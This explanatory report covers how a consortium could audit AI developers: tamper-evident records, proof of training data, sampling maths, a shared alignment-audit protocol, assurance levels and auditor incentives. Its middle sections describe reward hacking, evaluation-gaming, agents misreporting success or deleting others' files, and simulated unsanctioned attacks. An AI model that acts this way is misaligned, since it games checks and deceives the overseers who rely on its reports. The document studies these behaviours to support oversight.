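Neither document would show that a developer had broken a promise to let users opt out of training. A developer that trained on every conversation could truthfully state that it had used data from its chatbot, and so could one that trained only on conversations from users who had not opted out. The Act's preamble also states that the EU's AI Office should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

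The summary could still help an auditor, because the developer published it under threat of a fine. If the internal records show that a tenth of the web data came from a site missing from the published list, the developer would have to answer to the regulator as well as the consortium.

### How to show that nobody changed a record

Except for the published summary, all these records are stored on the company's own computers, where staff could edit them just before an audit. A *cryptographic commitment* makes later edits detectable. The company runs a record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code, then publishes the code and keeps the file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

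Outsiders could guess a short record such as "account 4417: opted out" by hashing every likely version until one matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeps the number with the record.

A *Merkle tree* combines the codes for all 8 million records into one, which is easier to publish than a separate code for each. Here is a tree for four records, with invented two-character codes instead of real ones, which typically have 64 characters.

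| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code for each record** | 7c | 19 | e4 | 52 |
| **Code for each pair** | a0 (from 7c and 19) | | 3f (from e4 and 52) | |
| **Code for the whole tree** | d8 (from a0 and 3f) | | | |

The company publishes only the last code, d8, which is called the root. Months later, an auditor asks for record 3. The company hands over the record with two codes from the tree, 52 and a0. The auditor hashes the record and gets e4, combines e4 with 52 to get 3f, and combines a0 with 3f to get d8. This matches the published root, so record 3 has not changed since the company published the root. The auditor does not need to see the other three records.

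If someone had changed record 3 in the meantime, its code might now be b1. The code for the pair might then be 66 and the root 09, which would not match. The method also works for very large datasets. Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so checking one record out of a billion takes only about 30 codes.

Since a company keeps collecting data, it needs a way to add entries. A *tamper-evident log* allows this and makes any change to old entries detectable. Public logs of web certificates work this way. After each addition, the company publishes a new root and proves, with a few codes, that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. The consortium should keep its own copy of every root, or a company could show one history to its auditor and another to a regulator.

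Users can still have their data deleted, because the log holds codes rather than conversations. The company erases the conversation and adds a dated entry to the log. But a code that the company can link to a person may count as personal data, so the log's designers would need legal advice.

A commitment proves that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. If the company labels a stolen dataset "licensed" or leaves 80,000 conversations off the list before committing to the record, the codes will still match. It could also commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

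Even so, the company has to commit to one account of its data before it knows which records the auditor will pick or which user will complain. If an employee later produces an email that contradicts the list, the company cannot replace the list. This would work only if the consortium required companies to publish the root before training starts. A root published the day before the audit would show only that nobody had changed the records since then.

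### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to connect training-data records to the model in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They defined a *proof of training data* as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a particular model.

In one approach, the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data in order, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that training uses, so it cannot choose convenient ones later. The verifier then repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. It doesn't require an exact match, because computer chips can introduce tiny differences.

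The verifier can also run a test that takes less compute. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. If the transcript lists a batch of recipes just before a saved copy of the model, that copy should do unusually well on those recipes. If it does not, the developer may have trained on something else.

In experiments on small language models, these checks caught many kinds of faked transcripts. Small additions are harder to catch, because a few hundred extra records in a huge dataset would hardly affect most stretches of training, and the verifier might not rerun the stretches that included them.

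The idea is still at the research stage in late 2026. Nobody has shown that the newer methods in *Training Witnesses* and *OPEN-1B* work on models as large as the leading commercial ones. A large developer would also have to give the verifier its training code and enough computing power to repeat parts of the run, which raises the secrecy problem again.

Until these methods work on the largest models, auditors will probably have to compare records from different systems. A dishonest company would then need to make its data list agree with the training program's log, the storage system's record of which files the program opened, and the bill for computing time. A company could still do this, but more employees would have to know about the deception.

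### How many records to check

The earlier formula for the chance of finding a leak can also tell an auditor how many records to draw. If *p* is the share of bad records and *c* is the desired chance of finding at least one, the sample has to contain

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

records, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from setting the chance of missing every bad record, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 1 − c. For a 95% chance when 1% of records are bad, it gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

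| Share of bad records | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, the random sample needs to be about 3 divided by the share of bad records. The size of the dataset barely matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. If one record in 100,000 is bad, a dataset of a billion records contains 10,000 bad ones, and an auditor needs to sample about 300,000 records. At two minutes per record, one person would need 10,000 hours to judge them, or about five years of full-time work.

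Auditors can avoid much of this work. A computer can compare every record with the opt-out list, so people need to sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether a text paraphrases an opted-out conversation. They can also sample from the part of the dataset where faults are most likely. If conversations make up one in 1,000 training records, and one in 100 of those conversations should have been removed, then one in 100,000 records in the whole dataset is bad. Auditors would need to sample about 300,000 records from the whole dataset, but only 299 from the conversations alone.

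If the auditor fails to recognise half of the bad records, the required sample rises from 299 records to 598. The formula also assumes that records are chosen at random, so the auditor should draw the record numbers after the company has published its root. The auditor should count any chosen record that the company cannot produce as bad, because otherwise the company could hide bad records by claiming to have lost them.

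An auditor would need to check about 12 million records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 harmful records planted among a billion.

Automatic screening can check all billion records, but only for problems its designers know how to recognise. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

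## What a shared alignment audit would examine

As well as checking the training data, an auditor has to find out what the company rewarded the model for and how the model now behaves, because a model trained on clean data can still behave badly. AI companies have no common procedure for this. The table sets out one that a consortium could adopt, in the order an auditor would follow.

| Step | What the company hands over | What counts as a failure | What could be identical across companies |
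|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Intended behaviour** | The dated statement of how the model should behave, and any private instructions that modify it | The private instructions contradict the statement, or it is too vague to test | The questions every statement must answer |
| **2. Training and rewards** | A list of training stages and sources of reward, with samples of attempts that scored well | The list leaves something out, or training rewarded forbidden behaviour | The form and its categories |
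| **3. Changes** | A log of what changed, why, and who approved it | Nobody approved a change, or the company released a different model from the one it tested | Nearly everything |
| **4. Behavioural tests** | Access to the finished model, and the results of the company's own tests | Forbidden behaviour is more common than a limit set beforehand | Scenarios, number of runs, scoring and limits |
| **5. Internals** | Supervised access to the model's inner workings | The company cannot explain evidence that conflicts with the model's outward behaviour | The questions and the scoring scale |
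| **6. Release** | The dated decision, the evidence behind it and any objections | The company released the model before the tests finished, or relaxed a limit after seeing the results | The form, the order of events and some minimum conditions |

### What the model is supposed to do

Without a written statement of the intended behaviour, a company could call any result intended. Anthropic publishes such a statement for its Claude models, called Claude's Constitution. One intended behaviour, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". An auditor can check this by giving the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. A promise that a model will be "helpful and responsible" would be much harder to check.

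A hypothetical company sells a coding agent, a model that writes software by working through many steps on its own. Programmers use small automatic checks to see whether a program still works. Under the company's statement, the agent must not delete a failing check to make its work look finished, and it must tell the user about anything it could not do.

The auditor needs the version of the statement in force when training began, because the company could otherwise rewrite the statement to fit the finished model. The auditor also needs the system prompt, the hidden instructions the company puts before each conversation. An instruction to keep the agent's summaries upbeat, for example, would undermine the company's own rule about admitting failure.

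Members could reasonably want their models to behave differently from one another. A consortium could still require each member's statement of intended behavior to cover the same questions, such as what the model should do when instructions conflict, when it cannot finish a task, or when it comes across a password that nobody meant it to have. The consortium would need to set a minimum standard for some answers, because otherwise the company with the least demanding statement would find the audit easiest to pass.

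### What training rewarded

A developer usually trains a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training on those scores makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

The model learns whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what the company wanted. If the coding agent scores a point whenever every check passes, it can earn the point by deleting a failing check instead of fixing the program. This is *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

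For each training stage, the company would give the auditor the data records, the graders' instructions, and saved copies of the model from the start and end. It would also let the auditor draw a random sample of high-scoring attempts. If the agent deleted a check in nine of 300 sampled attempts, training rewarded it for breaking the company's own rule in about 3% of its successes, which is a failure even if the finished model does well in tests.

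Training data helps an auditor narrow the search for bad habits. People can give a finished model endless tasks, and an auditor who sees only the model has to guess which ones will bring out a bad habit. If the training data shows that the model earned points for deleting checks, the auditor knows to look for that behaviour. Such habits can also spread to other behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

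A company's tasks and graders are among its most valuable secrets, so members would share only the form of the record. The record could list the stages, the type of grader used in each, the proportion of attempts each type scored, and how often people checked the graders' decisions.

### Who changed what

Companies rarely train a model in one uninterrupted run. Suppose an engineer notices on a Tuesday that a coding agent is deleting checks, changes the grader to penalise this, and resumes training from Monday's saved copy. This may be a sensible repair, but if the agent had been rewarded for deleting checks since the previous week, Monday's copy already had the habit. The auditor should then test whether the penalty removed the habit or only taught the agent to delete checks in ways the grader misses.

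Each entry in the log would give the date, the change, the reason for it, who proposed it, who approved it and which tests staff repeated afterwards. If an AI agent made the change, the entry should name the person responsible for it. The auditor can compare the log with the company's code repository, which records edits automatically. An unlogged edit to a grader would count as a failure, as would a change proposed and approved by the same person.

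A company could also test one version of a model and release another. To rule this out, it can publish a hash of the model file it tested, and the auditor can check that the file in use has the same hash. Since a new system prompt or safety filter can change a model's behaviour without changing the file, the log has to continue after release.

Nearly all of this step could be identical across companies, because the log's format reveals little about a company's methods. The log and the record of training stages together make up the process-alignment protocol.

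### When two rivals tested each other's models

The companies' own tests of behaviour are hard to compare, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in the summer of 2025 when each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. They published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to avoid interrupting the tests.

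Neither company's models did best on every test. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were very good at keeping to their system prompts when users tried to talk them out of it, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming. Anthropic found no serious misalignment, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

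OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. Some of its test conversations also came from people who had spent time looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Replaying those conversations to Claude showed whether Claude shared the weaknesses, but could easily have missed weaknesses that only Claude had.

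Technical details also made comparison harder. The two companies structure their hidden instructions differently, so OpenAI left out some of its usual tests. In one jailbreaking scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Some models did better when they reasoned before answering, but Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests when it reasoned first.

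The companies would also have needed to agree on what counted as a good result. On questions designed to tempt models into making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more facts. A hospital might prefer the refusals, while someone brainstorming names for a café would probably find them annoying. If each developer had stated beforehand how often its model should refuse to answer, the auditor could have compared the model with that target.

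The exercise covered only the fourth step of the protocol. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the interface any paying customer can use, so the tests could not show how Anthropic had trained them. But the tests were fairly easy to run, and OpenAI concluded that more standard software would make the next round easier.

### Petri, a shared testing tool

Some of that software now exists. Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a free program that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another.

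Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit that starts with a researcher's short instruction, such as "see whether the agent hides a failed task from its user". An auditor model turns this into a realistic scenario and plays the user over several turns. It also makes up the results of any software tools the target model tries to use, so the target can appear to delete a file when no file exists. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria.

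*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri, Anthropic's AI testing tool, in January. In May, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor model from the target, so researchers can adjust either without affecting the other. It also works with Bloom, another free tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth.

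Petri is a plausible starting point for a consortium because it already works on different companies' models. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran it on an OpenAI model before release and described the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Petri has also moved to Meridian Labs, so a competitor no longer controls it.

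Two auditors could still get different results from Petri if they used different instructions, auditor models or judges, so a consortium would have to standardize all three. It would also have to keep some instructions secret, as MLCommons does with its prompts, because Petri's own instructions are public.

The judge is another weak point. Efroni notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The proposed solution is to plant a known shortcut in each task and have a program record whether the model takes it. This reliably detects use of the planted shortcut, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find any others.

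### What a common test reveals

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, shows how useful a common test can be. It compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. The security company wrote 25 scenarios, which it keeps private, and averages each model's cheating rate across them. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

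| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

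Customers could not have learned this from the companies' separate reports. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an auditor has to judge each model separately instead of grading the whole company. A single grade for each model would also mislead. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

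Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be chance.

Low rates of cheating are also easy to miss. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs and each run is independent, the chance that it never cheats in n runs is 0.992ⁿ, which is about 37% for 125 runs and 9% for 300. An auditor would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once. A consortium should require members to publish the number of runs along with the rate, because finding no cheating in 20 runs is very weak evidence that a model doesn't cheat.

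Running more tests will not help if the scenarios miss the ways a model misbehaves. A model might often invent test results but never delete files, and an audit that only covered file handling would give it a perfect score. Most tests also involve one agent at a time, while customers increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An audit of a coding agent sold for use in teams should therefore include tests in a team.

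Cheating can also distort tests that aren't about cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that finds the answer key can look more capable than it is, so auditors need to read transcripts even when they aren't testing for cheating.

### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test is useful to the extent that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never cheats on a test it recognises. The auditor will measure a cheating rate of about 1%. Running more of the same tests will make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate of 10%.

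Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a scenario built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% with an added line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

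In the same experimenter's wider set of scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, whereas Gray Swan found that they cheated equally often. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The model may have become better at recognizing artificial temptations to cheat without becoming much more honest.

At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, and a false description shifted the results the opposite way from a true one. This may explain why peralice's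 extra line had such an effect, since it mentioned agents' behaviour.

Auditors therefore cannot correct for recognition just by adding a few points to every cheating rate, because a test may make a model look worse than it is. The problem also extends beyond tests, as several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

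An auditor can still measure how much recognizing a test matters by running each scenario twice, with and without a clear sign that it is a test, and reporting both rates. The auditor can also make the scenario more realistic. Anthropic explains that Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

The auditor can also look at real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a check that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work, so other users' rates may differ. A developer holds far more sessions and could let an auditor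 sample them, though it would have to keep its promises to users about who reads their conversations.

### Looking inside the model

A model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out an answer. Researchers can link some patterns in those numbers to ideas, such as a particular city or the possibility that the model is being tested. These links give auditors evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

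Anthropic used this method on Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals went through the transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

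That is useful to know, but cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The results make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is if recognition made it more cautious in those transcripts, and less safe than it is if recognition led it to take a fake danger less seriously. An auditor could try suppressing the pattern linked to tests and running the scenarios again, though the results might still be inconclusive because suppressing one pattern can disturb others.

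For this step, the company would let the auditor use the model under supervision on the company's own computers, along with the company's tools for reading the model's internals. Those tools have to be fitted to each model, so consortium members could share only the questions and the scoring scale. The same score might still mean different things at two companies if one had better tools.

Failure is also harder to define here than in the other steps. Suppose the coding agent reports that it has finished all its work while its internals show a pattern linked to deception. The pattern might also appear when the agent reads a detective story, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to investigate. If the company can neither explain the pattern nor show that the report was true, the auditor should record a failure.

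### The decision to release

The company makes the final decision on whether to release the model, and the auditor can examine how it reached that decision. The company would hand over a dated document listing the people who decided, the results they had seen, the risks they accepted and any objections from staff.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, so outsiders can compare the company's argument with the reviewers' responses. However, the report covered models already in use, so it could not have delayed their release.

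The order of events would matter most in a shared protocol. If a company set a limit of 1% for deleted checks, measured 3% and then raised the limit to 5%, the auditor should record a failure even if 5% would have been a reasonable limit to begin with. A company may have good reasons to release a model that missed a limit, for example if the model it replaces is worse. It should then have to give them in writing, under a senior executive's name.

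Members could use the same document and the same order of events, but they would find it much harder to agree on limits, which could delay a member's product. The consortium could begin with a few limits, such as barring release until the required tests have finished.

### Is it too early for a standard?

Many researchers would hesitate to fix any of this in a standard. After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*). If a consortium adopted today's tests, members might keep passing them long after the tests had stopped being informative. Companies would also have less reason to invent better tests, since only the official ones would count.

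A committee that took a year to approve a test could easily approve one that no longer worked. Petri went through three major versions in about seven months. A post by peralice reported that models often keep cheating when it is obvious they are being tested, and four days later Fable 5.2 appeared to break that pattern.

A consortium can standardise records before it standardises tests. A list of training stages, a log of changes and a dated release decision will be useful whichever tests prove best. Records are also more urgent, because an auditor can run a better test on a saved model in 2028, but nobody will be able to reconstruct who changed a grader in 2026 if nobody wrote it down. Members should therefore have to keep copies of their models as well as these records.

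This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because an audit should examine more than records. An AI consortium that checked only logs and signatures could achieve as little as certifying chemical companies did.

A reasonable compromise would be to standardize the records now and have each test expire after six months unless someone showed that it still worked. The consortium could require members to run a common set of tests, and publish the rates without a pass mark. When it replaced tests, it could run the old and new ones on the same models for one round, so that people could tell whether a model had improved or the test had become easier.

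<!-- Note to editor: the Marks et al. (March 2025) experiment is left out. The research tool marked that paper as not to be used, and none of the supplied pages covers it, so I did not write it up from memory. The value of training data to an auditor is argued in general terms under "What training rewarded". -->

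## Giving auditors access and keeping them independent

An auditor who relies on what a company chooses to disclose adds little assurance beyond the company's own claims. Reading training logs and interviewing engineers can reveal far more, but it also exposes trade secrets and gives the auditor more reason to stay on good terms with the company. A consortium therefore has to decide how much its auditors may see, and who chooses and pays them.

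### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level does not mean the company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
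|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, signed statements | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Already |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training data and logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with better protection for secrets |
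| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, computing records, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring software works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of the computer chips | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

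AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness, but only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies took the advice.

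### The opt-out promise at each level

Take the promise that no conversation from an opted-out account will enter a training dataset.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would read the company's policy, obtain a signed statement that staff follow it, and test the model. To strengthen the test, the auditor could open some accounts months beforehand, opt out of training, and type in invented facts, such as the name of a lighthouse keeper who collects blue kettles. If a later model reproduced these facts, that would suggest the company had trained on the conversations. If it did not, the model might still have been trained on them without retaining the facts. The auditor could then report only that the company says it excludes these conversations and that nothing in the tests contradicted this.

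An AAL-2 auditor could search samples of the training data. Suppose one in 100 opted-out conversations leaked into the training data, and the company supplies a random tenth of that data. Each opted-out conversation then has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in the sample. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor has to search for about 3,000 opted-out conversations, instead of the 300 needed with the full data, which software can easily do. The bigger danger is that the company picks a clean tenth, so the auditor should choose which files to open. Interviews also help, because an engineer might mention that the team once rebuilt a dataset from an old copy.

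In an AAL-3 audit, software would compare every conversation entering any training run with the opt-out list. The auditor would also check the company's computing records for undisclosed runs and repeat parts of the training to confirm which data produced the model. These checks would catch most attempts to hide a dataset, but they might fail if several employees worked together to tamper with the monitoring.

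Nobody can carry out an AAL-4 audit yet. In such an audit, several teams that the company had not chosen would arrive without warning, examine the chips for tampering and offer rewards to employees who revealed a secret training run. Their conclusion would be reliable even if the company's executives were trying to cheat.

A higher assurance level gives more confidence in an audit's factual findings, but it can't make up for a badly written standard. If the standard didn't cover summaries of conversations, a company could train on millions of them and still pass an audit at AAL-4.

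For this promise, a consortium could reasonably ask for an AAL-2 audit plus one part of AAL-3, the comparison of every training conversation with the opt-out list. The comparison is fairly simple if it runs on the company's own computers. It would catch the most likely failure, someone using an out-of-date file, but would miss a second dataset that the company kept hidden.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

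The simplest protection is for auditors to read documents at the company's offices, on its devices, and take no copies. But they will remember what they read, and the company can see which files interest them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work. An engineer would be less likely to criticise a manager to an evaluator if a colleague were in the room.

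The companies have also discussed barring evaluators based at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing companies, which is one of a consortium's main purposes. It would also stretch a small workforce, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations devoted to testing frontier AI employ only a few hundred people for that work.

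Another method is to split the audit between teams, so that nobody learns enough to copy the company's methods. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", who read the other side's confidential files but take no part in business decisions that the files could influence. But some faults appear only when the teams' information is combined. If one team held the opt-out list and another held the training files, neither could find opted-out data in the training files. A lead auditor therefore has to be able to combine what the teams hold.

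A controlled computing environment can do this without showing anybody the conversations. The auditor writes a program, the company loads its data, and only an agreed result comes out, such as the number of matches. The same environment can hide the auditor's test questions from the company. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried such a system, made by the non-profit OpenMined, only on small models that were not in commercial use. The auditor still needs evidence that the company loaded the right data, because a search of the wrong file can also return zero matches.

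AI could read material that is too sensitive to share in full, such as thousands of internal messages, and summarize it for the auditor. But the summary could leave out an important message, and if the company's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the product under audit. The auditor should choose the model and check its summaries against a random sample of the original messages.

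None of these methods settles what the auditor may publish. A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an auditor might find that opted-out conversations got into the training data because the company translated them before checking them against the opt-out list. The public would want to know the cause, but explaining it would reveal how the company prepares its data.

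A company that redacts a document can let the auditor read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done for Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Without this rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate. Financial auditors already follow a similar principle.

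### When a conclusion should expire

If an auditor clears a chatbot in January, and in March the company trains it on February's conversations without changing its name, the auditor's conclusion remains true only of a model that customers no longer use.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and become invalid automatically when one of them changes. Different findings would expire at different times.

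| Finding | What should end it |
|---|---|
| **The training data contained no opted-out conversations** | Further training on new data |
| **The model cheated in fewer than 1% of test runs** | Further training, or a change to its hidden instructions, tools or filters |
| **Two people approve every change to a grader** | A reorganisation, new training software, or the passing of a year |

The hard part is deciding how big a change must be to require a new audit. A company might edit its model's hidden instructions every week. If each edit triggered a full audit, the company would have a reason to put off small safety fixes. The auditor could instead rerun a short set of automatic tests after every change, and do a full audit only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

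The company would also have to report each change. Outsiders can partly check this with software that looks for shifts in a model's "fingerprint", the pattern of its answers to fixed questions. Auditors' methods can also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### The oversight board that followed Enron

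Auditors who depend on a client for future work have a reason to overlook problems they find. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning consulting fees from Enron.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. American accountants had largely policed themselves until then. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body under the SEC, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The board decides which firms may do this work, inspects their audits, and can fine or bar them. The Act also limited the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

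But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that the Act did not require it.

Brundage and colleagues judge that even after the Act set up the board, financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger failures. The board's effect on audit quality is hard to separate from that of the rest of the Act, which also made executives certify their companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues also cite a study of financial auditing in which a smaller reform, requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, improved results.

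An AI version of the board could help in similar ways, such as by reading an auditor's working papers and finding that the auditor never opened the training data. But this would usually happen after the audit, when the auditor had already decided whether to upset the client.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The Indian state of Gujarat let economists test a more radical change. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

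In practice, plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

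1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

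Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network.

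Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. This suggests that incentives caused the difference, rather than honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

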